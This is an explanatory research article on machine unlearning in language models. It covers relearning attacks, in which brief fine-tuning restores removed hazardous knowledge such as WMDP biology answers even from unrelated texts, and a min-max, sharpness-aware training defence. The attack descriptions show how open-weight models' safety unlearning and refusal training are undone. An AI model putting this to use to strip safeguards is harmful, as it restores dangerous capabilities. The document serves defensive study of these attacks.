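# Min-max training of language-model unlearning against worst-case weight changes

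## What is a relearning attack, and why does ordinary unlearning fail against it?

Machine unlearning is the practice of altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. There are legal and safety reasons to do this to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. European data-protection rules give people a right to have personal data deleted, authors have gone to court over books in training sets, and some developers want a model that can explain cell biology without also helping someone build a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the data would be the cleanest solution, but current models are so large that doing this for every request costs too much, so researchers look for ways to adjust the existing model.

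A language model is a function that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does at some task; the usual training loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The gradient of a loss is the direction of weight change in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights in many small steps the opposite way. Fine-tuning is a further, usually short, round of such steps on a model that has already finished its main training. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model, and a relearning attack undoes them by fine-tuning it again.

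### The standard objective and three ways to fill it in

Unlearning starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the data whose influence is to go, and the retain set holds data on which the model should keep performing. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the standard problem as

min over θ of ℓ_f(θ) + λ ℓ_r(θ)

where θ stands for the weights. The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model has forgotten the forget set, and the retain loss ℓ_r is low when the model still performs on the retain set. The retain weight λ, zero or larger, sets the exchange rate between them. With λ at zero, nothing stops the training from wrecking the whole model; with λ very large, the model barely moves. The retain loss is often just the usual training loss on the retain set, so methods differ mostly in their choice of ℓ_f.

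Gradient difference (GradDiff) makes the simplest choice. Write p_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to text y after prompt x. The usual loss is the average of −log p_θ(y|x), and GradDiff flips its sign on the forget set:

ℓ_f(θ) = average over the forget set of log p_θ(y|x)

Lowering this number makes the forget text as improbable as possible, which amounts to running training backwards. But the logarithm has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, in a simple classifier, the gradient stays roughly the same size even on examples the model has already forgotten, so each further step changes the weights about as much as the last. When they trained a language model on this loss without a retain loss, it soon produced gibberish, which they called catastrophic collapse.

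Their remedy was negative preference optimisation (NPO). It borrows from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half and puts the forget text there:

ℓ_f(θ) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β), with r = p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)

Here p_ref is the probability under the original model and β is a positive constant. The ratio r starts at 1 and falls as the forget text becomes less likely. Differentiating gives GradDiff's gradient multiplied, for each example, by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). That factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero with r, so NPO pushes the model away from a passage less strongly as the passage becomes less likely. The push weakens slowly. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the probability of a passage must drop by a factor of ten billion before the multiplier falls to about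 0.18. A drop that large is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long passage is a product over many tokens. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches GradDiff.

Representation misdirection (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its representation. In the definition that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives, RMU pushes the representations of forget-set tokens at a chosen layer towards a fixed random target:

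ℓ_f(θ) = average over the forget set of ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖²

where h_θ(x) is the representation, u is a random vector of length 1 and c is a scaling number. RMU's retain loss has the same shape, but its target is whatever representation the original model produced. On hazardous text the later layers then receive something close to noise, while on ordinary text they receive roughly what they always did.

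### What the benchmarks measure

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this representation-based method and a test for it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The published version of the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge that is adjacent to dangerous knowledge or a step towards it, and the team removed items its experts judged sensitive. The team kept 122 of these sensitive biology questions as a private check, and its models scored about the same on them as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

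The unlearning methods never train on the WMDP questions. The biology forget set consists of research papers on related topics, and the retain set in most experiments is general Wikipedia text. Unlearning effectiveness on WMDP is one minus accuracy. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 0.75, the practical maximum. Utility usually means accuracy on MMLU, a general exam across 57 subjects.

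*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) deals with copyright and privacy instead. Its News part splits BBC articles at random into forget, retain and hold-out sets. Its Books part uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them as the retain set. This is a hard case because the model should lose the text of the novels but keep facts about their world. The two main scores are verbatim memorisation (VerbMem), which measures how far the model's continuation of a passage overlaps with the real one, and knowledge memorisation (KnowMem), which measures how well its answers to questions about the text match the correct ones. Both should be low on the forget set, and KnowMem should stay high on the retain set.

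MUSE also checks for privacy leakage and tests how well unlearning methods handle large forget sets and repeated deletion requests. None of its criteria involves an attacker who changes the weights.

### The attack as an optimisation

A relearning attack is fine-tuning that starts from the unlearned model and aims to bring the removed knowledge back. Call the unlearned weights θ_u. Fan and colleagues write the attack as

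min over δ of ℓ_relearn(θ_u + δ), measured on a small relearning set

where the weight perturbation δ is the total change that the attacker's fine-tuning makes. The loss ℓ_relearn can be the usual training loss or the negative of the forget loss. For GradDiff these are the same thing, since its forget loss is the usual loss with the sign flipped: the attacker simply turns training the right way round again. The relearning set is typically a small part of the forget set. It can also be unrelated material, and Fan and colleagues tried news stories, school mathematics problems and film reviews.

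Anyone who can fine-tune the model can carry out a relearning attack. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes two such attackers, one who has downloaded a model with public weights and one who rents access to a company's fine-tuning service and never sees the weights. Neither needs the original model or the full forget set.

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can apply unlearning again after the customer has finished, before it serves the model, and Li and colleagues proposed roughly that. A developer who has published the weights cannot do this, and Li and colleagues wrote that their method did not prevent relearning in open-source models. An unlearned model with open weights therefore has to resist relearning without further unlearning. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), most published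 evaluations assume an adversary who can only send prompts, so they do not test this case.

If the relearning data contain the answers to the test questions, the model may just be learning them as any model would, so a high score afterwards is little evidence about whether the unlearning worked. An informative test uses relearning data from which nobody could work out the answers.

### How the weakness came to light in 2024

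The first of three influential studies, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024), examined "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Meta's Llama-2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned in 2023 to remove its knowledge of the novels. On their measure, a GPT-4 rating of how familiar the model's text was with the Harry Potter world, it scored 77% below the original Llama-2. Lynch and colleagues then fine-tuned it on excerpts from the first three books. After training on 8,000 sentences, around a tenth of the whole series, its score came close to the original's. Hu and colleagues later objected that some of the test prompts could be answered directly from those three books, so the model may have learned some answers from the excerpts rather than recovered them.

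Their own experiments, from June 2024, tested whether fine-tuning could recover words that were missing from the relearning data. In one, they fine-tuned a model that had unlearned the novels on passages stripped of every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model produced the name again. A second experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of fictional authors, whose facts a model can't have learned anywhere else. Fine-tuning on questions about an author's other books brought back the title of a book that the relearning data never mentioned. In both settings, the attack recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. It worked less well against models that had unlearned for longer, and more fine-tuning did not always help. On TOFU, success declined after about 40 steps.

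For WMDP, Hu and colleagues built the relearning data from public articles instead of the forget set. The articles gave general background on the topics of 15 questions, and the team checked that the text did not directly answer any test question. An AI judge then graded free-form answers to 70 questions. For a model unlearned by gradient ascent (GradDiff's forget loss without the retain loss), the average score rose from 1.27 to 6.2 after relearning. On one sample question, the original model scored 8, the unlearned model 1 and the relearned model 8.

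In September 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues compared RMU and NPO with ordinary refusal training by DPO in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used Zephyr-7B, an open model that answers 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. All three methods brought its accuracy below 30%. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on a handful of texts.

| WMDP biology accuracy, % (original model: 64.4) | RMU | NPO | DPO refusal training |
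|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Training on ten texts from the retain set, which deliberately excludes the hazardous material, restored about 92% of what RMU had taken away and two-thirds of what NPO had. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. With 1,000 such texts, all three models recovered fully. A model can't learn this much about dangerous pathogens from ten documents on other subjects, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RMU was built to remove such knowledge, yet it lost more of its effect than refusal training did. However, the retain set came from WMDP's own subject collections, which include general biology, so its texts were unrelated to the hazardous questions but not to the field.

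### What later work has found

Two more years of new methods have not made unlearning much more resistant to relearning. In a test of forgetting 1% of the TOFU authors, *BLADE* (2026) reached 0.97 and NPO 0.64 on a score that combines forgetting with retained ability, using an AI judge. Yet BLADE's own developers report that it suffers after a single pass of fine-tuning over the forget set, as does the strongest rival in their comparison. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, treat it as settled that relearning easily undoes NPO-style edits.

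Newer studies show more clearly how much a method's apparent robustness depends on the attacker's data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared relearning on forget data, on retain data and on both together. Using both recovered the most forgotten content for every method, and a model could look robust against retain data alone but recover most of that content when forget data was added. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods like NPO generally resist relearning on the forgotten subject better, while methods like RMU hold up better under fine-tuning on other subjects. The RMU finding seems to conflict with the ten-text result, unless general biology counts as the same subject, which it arguably does.

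A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has damaged it generally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran one attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten WMDP questions, and the version made with a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30. Some other versions hardly recovered, but their general behaviour had already collapsed, and a broken model answers few questions before or after an attack. Any claim of resistance therefore has to come with a utility score.

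### Why the knowledge comes back so easily

No unlearning method can prevent all relearning, because even a model that has never seen a subject can learn it from enough text. But this doesn't explain why unlearned models recover the knowledge so quickly, or why they can do so from text that doesn't contain the answers.

Ordinary unlearning most likely fails against relearning because training can satisfy the standard objective without removing the stored knowledge. GradDiff and NPO score the model's output probabilities on the forget set, and RMU scores the representations at one layer. Training can lower any of these losses just by blocking the route from the knowledge to the output. The retain loss probably adds to the effect, since the weights that support hazardous biology also support the ordinary biology that the model should keep. The clearest example is RMU, which updates only three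 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, while an attacker may change all of them. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weak resistance to this mismatch. Shankar and colleagues similarly conclude that gradient ascent in general follows a new path rather than reversing the original training, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. None of the method families they reviewed produced a model equivalent to one that had never seen the forget set.

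A short fine-tuning run moves the unlearned weights θ_u to θ_u + δ, where δ is small. The standard unlearning objective evaluates the forget loss only at θ_u, so it gives the same score to a model that still fails the questions after a few steps of fine-tuning and to one that answers them.

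## What does the min-max objective say?

Fan and colleagues propose to score the forget loss at the worst point near the current weights instead of at the weights themselves. Their objective is

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λ ℓ_r(θ)

The bracketed term is the inner maximisation, which searches for the small weight perturbation δ that most undoes the forgetting. The outer minimisation trains the weights θ so that even this perturbation undoes little of it.

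### From the attack to the objective

A relearning attacker minimises ℓ_relearn(θ_u + δ) over δ. Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker wants exactly the opposite of what the defender wants, so they set ℓ_relearn = −ℓ_f. Minimising the negative of a number is the same as maximising the number:

min over δ of −ℓ_f(θ_u + δ) = −[ max over δ of ℓ_f(θ_u + δ) ]

The attacker looks for the δ that gives the highest forget loss, within a limit on the size of δ. The defender wants the forget loss to be low even with that δ, so the min-max objective replaces ℓ_f(θ) in the standard unlearning objective with this maximum.

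The attack formula put no limit on δ, but the min-max objective needs one. Without it, θ + δ could be any set of weights, so the maximum would be the same whatever θ the defender chose, and training could not improve the forget term.

Setting the two losses opposite also makes the problem much easier. When attacker and defender have unrelated losses, the problem is bi-level, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another, and the defender's gradient needs an extra term for how the attacker's best reply shifts as the weights change. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) deals with this harder kind of problem. Its defender plays against an auditor who tries to tell forget-set examples from test examples, so the method has to differentiate through the auditor's own optimisation. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang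 and colleagues, 2021), a study of image classifiers, points out that the bi-level problem becomes a min-max problem when the attacker's loss is the negative of the defender's. If the attacker's reply is also exactly the best one, the extra term disappears. Three of that paper's authors later worked on the unlearning objective.

The assumption is more realistic for some forget losses than for others. It holds exactly for GradDiff, where the simulated attacker fine-tunes on the forget set. With NPO, the simulated attacker also makes the forget text more likely, but it concentrates on the passages the model has forgotten least, because NPO's gradient is larger for those. An ordinary fine-tuning attack doesn't favor those passages. The assumption is least realistic for RMU, because its forget loss is highest when the representations are as far as possible from the random target, and they can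 be far from it in many ways that restore no knowledge.

The attacker in the attack formula also has less data, only a small relearning set, while the inner maximisation uses the full forget set. The simulated attacker is therefore better informed than most real ones.

### Who moves first, and what ρ and p do

Fan and colleagues call the unlearned model the leader and the attacker the follower. The defender commits to θ, and the attacker sees θ before choosing δ. Events happen in the same order when a developer publishes a model's weights.

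Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stress that for functions as irregular as neural-network losses, changing which player moves first generally changes the answer. One of their examples, the function sin(x + y), has the same form as the relearning problem. If a model has a single weight θ and the forget loss is sin θ, an attacker who adds δ to the weight changes the loss to sin(θ + δ). When δ can be any number, an attacker who moves second can always raise the forget loss to 1, while a defender who moves second can always lower it to −1.

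Limiting |δ| to at most ρ can help the defender. The defender's best choice is then the bottom of the dip, θ = −π/2, and the attacker can raise the loss only to −cos ρ (for ρ up to π). That is −1 when ρ is 0, about −0.88 when ρ is 0.5, and 0 when ρ is π/2.

In the full objective, ρ is the radius of the norm ball that constrains the perturbation δ. When ρ = 0, δ must be zero, and the formula reduces to the standard objective. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so for fixed weights, increasing ρ either raises the worst-case forget loss or leaves it unchanged.

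The radius ρ also affects which solution minimizes the objective. Suppose the forget loss has two dips, one sharp and one flat. In the sharp dip, the loss is 0 at the bottom and 0.5 at a distance of 0.01. In the flat dip, it is 0.2 at the bottom and 0.22 at the same distance. The sharp dip minimizes the standard objective, because 0 is less than 0.2, but the flat dip minimizes the min-max objective with ρ = 0.01, because 0.22 is less than 0.5. According to Shankar and colleagues, plain NPO leaves a model in a sharp dip, where the small weight changes of a relearning attack can reverse the unlearning.

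Fan and colleagues used a radius of ρ = 0.01 and also tested 0.001 and 0.1 on the Harry Potter books of the MUSE benchmark. At 0.001, verbatim memorisation after relearning was 70.9, no better than the 67.5 of plain NPO. It fell to 58.4 at 0.01 and to 53.0 at 0.1, but at 0.1 the score for knowledge of the retain set also dropped, from 35.5 to 23.9. They write that so large a radius prevents the model from forgetting effectively. However, both forget-set scores before the attack were zero at all three radii, which suggests that the problem is the loss of retain-set knowledge instead.

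The meaning of a value of ρ depends on the norm p, which determines how the size of δ is measured. Fan and colleagues use p = 2 by default, the ordinary straight-line length. With p = ∞, the size would be the largest change to any single weight. In a model with seven billion weights, a perturbation of length 0.01 under p = 2, spread evenly, changes each weight by about one ten-millionth. Under p = ∞, a perturbation of size 0.01 could change every weight by 0.01 at once.

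### Why the perturbation enters only the forget loss

The retain loss does not include δ. If the same δ entered both terms, the simulated attacker could increase the objective by damaging the model's ordinary abilities. A real attacker wants a working model with its dangerous knowledge restored, so they have no reason to do this.

Leaving δ out of the retain loss makes the simulated attacker unrealistic in another way, because nothing penalizes it for damaging the rest of what the model can do. The training therefore also has to defend against perturbations that bring back the forget text but ruin everything else. These would be of little use to a real attacker, so the objective is stricter than necessary in this respect.

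Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, perturb the retain and forget losses separately. The perturbation in the retain loss is meant to keep retained performance stable under small weight changes, not to represent an attacker. They also treat forgetting as a threshold to reach instead of a weighted term. Fan and colleagues' plots suggest that the forget loss matters more for relearning. The retain loss around the unlearned weights looked much the same with plain NPO as with its smoothed variants, while the loss surfaces on the forget set differed clearly.

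### What a solution would guarantee

Suppose training ends at weights θ*, and the exact value of the inner maximum there is v. Then

ℓ_f(θ* + δ) ≤ v for every δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ρ

No perturbation within the radius raises the forget loss above v. This follows from the definition of a maximum, and it holds whatever data, training algorithm or number of steps the attacker uses to reach θ* + δ, as long as the weights end up inside the ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes the same argument for image classifiers, that no permitted attack can succeed if the worst-case loss is small.

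The guarantee still holds if the outer minimisation is poor, but v is higher than it could have been. If the inner search misses the true maximum, the computed v is too low and the inequality may be false. Jin and colleagues note that solving such problems exactly is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Fan and colleagues estimate the worst perturbation with a single gradient step, so their trained models don't have this guarantee.

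Experiments on image classifiers give some evidence that approximate searches can come close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran the inner search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which suggests that much worse alterations were not easy to find. But those searches changed the pixels of small images, and a search over billions of weights could behave quite differently.

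Even an exact solution would guarantee nothing about weights outside the ball, and the forget loss could rise sharply just beyond the boundary. The ball is defined by total distance from θ*, so an attacker who takes ten steps of length ρ in one direction ends up at ten times the radius.

A guarantee about one loss also would not extend to another. On WMDP, for example, a model trained with GradDiff or NPO might give the forget-set papers a very low probability throughout the ball and still answer the test questions correctly at some point in it.

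Another weakness is that v limits only the average loss over the forget set. NPO's loss is never negative, so with N passages no single passage can have a loss above N × v, which is a very loose limit when N is in the thousands. GradDiff's loss has no lower bound, so limiting the average doesn't limit the loss on any single passage. The model could fully recover one passage while the others were improbable enough to keep the average down. In discussing their own version, Choi and colleagues also warn that robustness to weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks or adversarial prompts.

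### Where the idea comes from

Optimising for the worst case is an old idea, which Mądry and colleagues trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They applied it to adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Their objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, L the training loss and S the set of permitted changes, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Training on such worst-case inputs is called adversarial training. Many earlier defences answered particular attacks. Mądry and colleagues instead defined the class of attacks first and then trained against all of it. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

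Fan and colleagues keep this structure but add δ to the weights instead of the input, and they move the maximum outside the average. In adversarial training each image gets its own worst δ, but a model has only one set of weights, so a relearning attacker has to find a single δ that works for the whole forget set.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) had already added weight perturbations to adversarial training. It addressed the gap between training and test robustness, which was large in one adversarially trained network that withstood attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of test images. The method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), searches for the worst inputs and the worst weight change together, then trains the network against both. The weight change is meant to flatten the loss, not to simulate an attacker who alters the weights,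 because networks with flatter losses had smaller gaps.

AWP limits the change in each layer to a fixed fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights, ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖, whereas Fan and colleagues' unlearning objective sets one absolute limit for all the weights together. One reason for AWP's relative limit is that, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Language models contain pairs of weight matrices that can be rescaled in the same way. Under an absolute limit, two models with identical behaviour can therefore have different worst-case forget losses, so the flatness that the unlearning objective rewards depends partly on how a model's weights are scaled.

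A later study of AWP, *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), found that small weight perturbations improved robustness to altered images, while large ones reduced it. It attributes the reduction to the capacity the network needs to resist the weight changes. The loss of retained knowledge at ρ = 0.1 in the unlearning experiments fits that pattern.

### Where the objective matches SAM, and where it differs

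The closest relative is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Their objective is

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖_p ≤ ρ of L_S(w + ε) ] + λ‖w‖²

where w stands for the weights, ε for the perturbation and L_S for the ordinary loss on the training data. They wanted models that do better on new data. They proved that, with high probability and under some technical conditions, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within distance ρ plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². The penalty λ‖w‖² is a simplified stand-in for that term. In their experiments SAM lowered the test error of one CIFAR-10 network from 2.2% to 1.6%.

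Replacing L_S with ℓ_f in SAM's bracketed worst-case loss gives the forget term of the unlearning objective, with p and ρ playing the same roles. The other parts of the two objectives differ.

| Method | What the inner step changes | Second term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | each input separately | none | correct answers on altered inputs |
| AWP | inputs and weights | none | the same, on new images |
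| SAM | weights | λ × squared size of the weights | lower error on new data |
| Min-max unlearning | weights, in the forget loss only | λ × retain loss | forgetting that survives fine-tuning |

SAM applies one loss to all the training data, while the unlearning objective applies SAM to the forget set and uses ordinary training on the retain set. In SAM, λ limits the size of the weights, whereas in unlearning it sets how much retained ability counts relative to forgetting. Foret and colleagues' theorem doesn't automatically apply to unlearning, because it assumes a loss that is never negative, which rules out GradDiff's, and because it concerns performance on new data rather than resistance to an attacker.

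In SAM, the radius ρ is a setting to tune, and Foret and colleagues picked the value that gave the best results on held-out data. In a defence, ρ should reflect how far an attacker can move the weights, but Fan and colleagues also chose it by search.

Later theory has weakened the case that SAM improves generalisation. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves, in an idealised convex setting, that models at flat minima can do poorly on new data and that SAM can settle at a minimum that isn't flat. The first result matters little for unlearning, where the aim is a flat forget loss. The second is more worrying because the defence depends on SAM producing that flatness, though the paper doesn't show how often SAM fails to do so in large networks.

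### Other uses of the objective

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies SAM-based unlearning to models that process images as well as text, to try to erase their hallucinations so that relearning doesn't bring them back.

Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, don't train on the same min-max objective but use it to argue which weights to update. They conclude that an unlearning method that changes only some weights should change those along which the original training loss is flattest. They measure flatness with the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, where a small entry means that the loss curves little as that weight changes. They argue that robust unlearning needs a wide minimum in the forget loss, and that a weight in a wide minimum of the training loss can't also be in a wide minimum of the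 forget loss, so it should change first.

The argument is doubtful because flipping the sign of a loss turns a minimum into a maximum without making it flatter or sharper. At the original weights, the forget loss is therefore near a maximum in the sharp directions as well as the flat ones, and this gives no reason to start with the flat ones. The paper is also inconsistent about its rule. Its derivation and results support choosing the smallest Hessian entries, but its abstract and description of the experiments specify the largest.

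The experiments tested unlearning of wrong labels in two small image classifiers, the larger with about 11 million weights. With 2,500 of 50,000 images randomly mislabelled, updating the selected layer gave 86.7% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 85.2% for updating the last layer. Malekmohammadi and colleagues use the objective to argue for robustness, but they ran no relearning attack, so their results don't test that robustness.

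## How is the worst-case weight change found during training?

Fan and colleagues approximate the worst-case weight change using SAM's shortcut. They compute one gradient of the forget loss and take a single step of length ρ along it. An exact search would have to cover a ball in billions of dimensions and be repeated after every training update.

### The one-step perturbation

Close to the current weights, a smooth loss is almost a straight slope. Write g for ∇ℓ_f(θ), the gradient of the forget loss. For a small perturbation δ,

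ℓ_f(θ + δ) ≈ ℓ_f(θ) + gᵀδ

where gᵀδ multiplies each weight's gradient by its change and adds up the results. The approximation is first-order, meaning that it uses the slope of the loss and ignores its curvature. Only gᵀδ depends on δ, so the search comes down to making gᵀδ as large as possible while ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gᵀδ can't exceed ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points along g. The solution is therefore

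δ* = ρ g / ‖g‖₂

With GradDiff, δ* is simply one fine-tuning step on the forget text, rescaled to length ρ.

The rescaling matters more for NPO, whose gradient shrinks as the model forgets. Dividing by ‖g‖₂ keeps the simulated attack at full length however small the gradient becomes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that image classifiers trained with SAM do just as well without this division, but with NPO, leaving it out would make the simulated attack shrink as the model forgets.

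For other norms the argument is the same but the best direction changes. Foret and colleagues give the general solution, in which weight i changes by

ρ sign(g_i) |g_i|^(q−1) / (‖g‖_q^q)^(1/p), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

| Norm | Perturbation | Predicted rise in the forget loss |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | the whole gradient, rescaled to length ρ | ρ × length of the gradient |
| p = ∞ | every weight moves by ρ, in the direction of its gradient's sign | ρ × sum of the gradient's absolute entries |
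| p = 1 | only the weight with the largest gradient moves, by ρ | ρ × largest absolute entry |

Foret and colleagues got better test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with p = 2 than with p = ∞. This supports p = 2 for generalisation but doesn't show which norm best describes a relearning attacker.

*Lookbehind-SAM* (2023) describes another option, adaptive SAM, which divides each weight's change by the weight's size before measuring the length of the overall change. Without this division, rescaling a network's layers changes its measured flatness. With it, the same first-order argument gives a change proportional to θ_i² g_i, so larger weights change more.

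### The training algorithm

Each training step goes as follows, with η for the step size:

1. Draw a batch of forget-set text and a batch of retain-set text.
2. Compute the forget gradient g = ∇ℓ_f(θ) at the current weights.
3. Compute δ* = ρg/‖g‖₂ and add it to the weights.
4. Compute the forget gradient again at the perturbed weights, ∇ℓ_f(θ + δ*).
5. Remove δ* and compute the retain gradient ∇ℓ_r(θ) at the original weights.
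6. Update the original weights: θ ← θ − η[∇ℓ_f(θ + δ*) + λ∇ℓ_r(θ)].

The algorithm uses the gradient from line 2 only to find the perturbation. The weight update uses the forget gradient from line 4, which the algorithm computes at one set of weights and applies to another.

In standard SAM, lines 2 and 4 use the same batch. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) tried a different batch for each and found that this removed all of SAM's benefit. The min-max objective is defined with a single perturbation that undoes forgetting across the whole forget set, but each training step simulates an attacker who only has to undo it on one batch. This is easier, so the average of the batch-wise maxima is at least as high as the maximum over the full set. Training is stricter than the objective in this respect, and its simulated attacker is closer to a real one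 who has only a few examples.

Ordinary unlearning needs two gradients per step, one for each loss. The min-max version needs three, which is 50% more work if the batches are the same size. This relative increase is smaller than in SAM, which goes from one gradient to two, because the min-max version perturbs the weights only for the forget loss. The training program also has to store δ* to subtract it from the weights later.

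Using a smaller batch in line 2 reduces the computation. In the image-recognition study, using 20% of the batch for the perturbation gave equivalent performance, and each training step took 20–40% longer than without SAM, compared with 100% longer for full SAM. For unlearning, the same change would reduce the count from 3 gradients to about 2.2. A multi-step attacker increases the count because each further inner step needs another forget gradient.

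### A worked example with two weights

Take a model with only two weights and these losses:

ℓ_f = ½(10θ₁² + θ₂²)
ℓ_r = ½[(θ₁ − 1)² + θ₂²]

The forget loss is lowest at (0, 0) and the retain loss at (1, 0), so their minima differ only in θ₁. The forget loss's Hessian H, the matrix of its second derivatives, is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so the loss is ten times as curved along θ₁ as along θ₂. These entries are H's eigenvalues, the curvatures along its eigenvectors, which here are the θ₁ and θ₂ axes.

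Start at θ = (0.3, 0.4), with ρ = 0.1, λ = 1 and η = 0.1. The forget loss is 0.53 and its gradient is (10 × 0.3, 0.4) = (3, 0.4), which has length 3.027. The perturbation is

δ* = 0.1 × (3, 0.4) / 3.027 ≈ (0.099, 0.013)

At the perturbed weights (0.399, 0.413), the forget loss is about 0.882. The first-order approximation predicts 0.53 + 0.1 × 3.027 ≈ 0.833, which is 0.049 too low because it ignores curvature. The slope gets steeper between the original weights and the perturbed ones.

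The forget gradient at the perturbed weights is (3.991, 0.413), and the retain gradient at the original weights is (−0.7, 0.4). Their sum is (3.291, 0.813), so the update moves the weights to about (−0.029, 0.319). An ordinary unlearning step would use (3, 0.4) as the forget gradient and move the weights to (0.07, 0.32).

| | Weights | Forget loss | Highest forget loss within 0.1 | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
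| Start | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.530 | 0.882 | 0.325 |
| After an ordinary step | (0.070, 0.320) | 0.076 | 0.199 | 0.484 |
| After a min-max step | (−0.029, 0.319) | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.580 |

The two steps differ by 0.099 in θ₁ and by only 0.001 in θ₂. The perturbation points mostly along θ₁, and the forget gradient changes ten times as fast in that direction, so almost all of the extra movement is along θ₁. This extra movement lowers the worst-case forget loss and raises the retain loss.

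With these settings, the min-max step is too large. The min-max objective is the sum of the last two columns, which is 0.72 after the min-max step but 0.68 after the ordinary one. The objective is lowest at (0, 0), and a step size of 0.1 moves θ₁ past 0. With half the step size, the min-max step gives the lower total.

### What the update leaves out

The perturbation δ* depends on θ, because moving the weights changes the gradient that determines it. By the chain rule, the derivative of ℓ_f(θ + δ*(θ)) is

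∇ℓ_f(θ + δ*) + (∂δ*/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ℓ_f(θ + δ*)

The algorithm keeps the first term and drops the second. *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023) lists this as SAM's second approximation, separate from the straight-slope approximation that produced δ*. If δ* were the true worst perturbation, the dropped term would vanish, but a single gradient step only approximates the worst perturbation. To leading order, the dropped term is

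(ρ²/‖g‖₂) H(I − vvᵀ)Hv, with v = g/‖g‖₂

Here v is the gradient rescaled to length 1, and multiplying a vector by I − vvᵀ removes its component along v. In the worked example, the dropped term is about (0.005, −0.004), negligible next to the forget gradient of (3.991, 0.413). But the term has ‖g‖₂ in its denominator, so if the gradient had the same direction and a hundredth of the length, the dropped term would be nearly two-thirds as long as the forget gradient the algorithm uses.

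Foret and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a CIFAR-10 network with and without the dropped terms. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction during the first half of training, then diverged as the network neared convergence. The network trained without the terms had the lower test error, and the researchers could not explain why.

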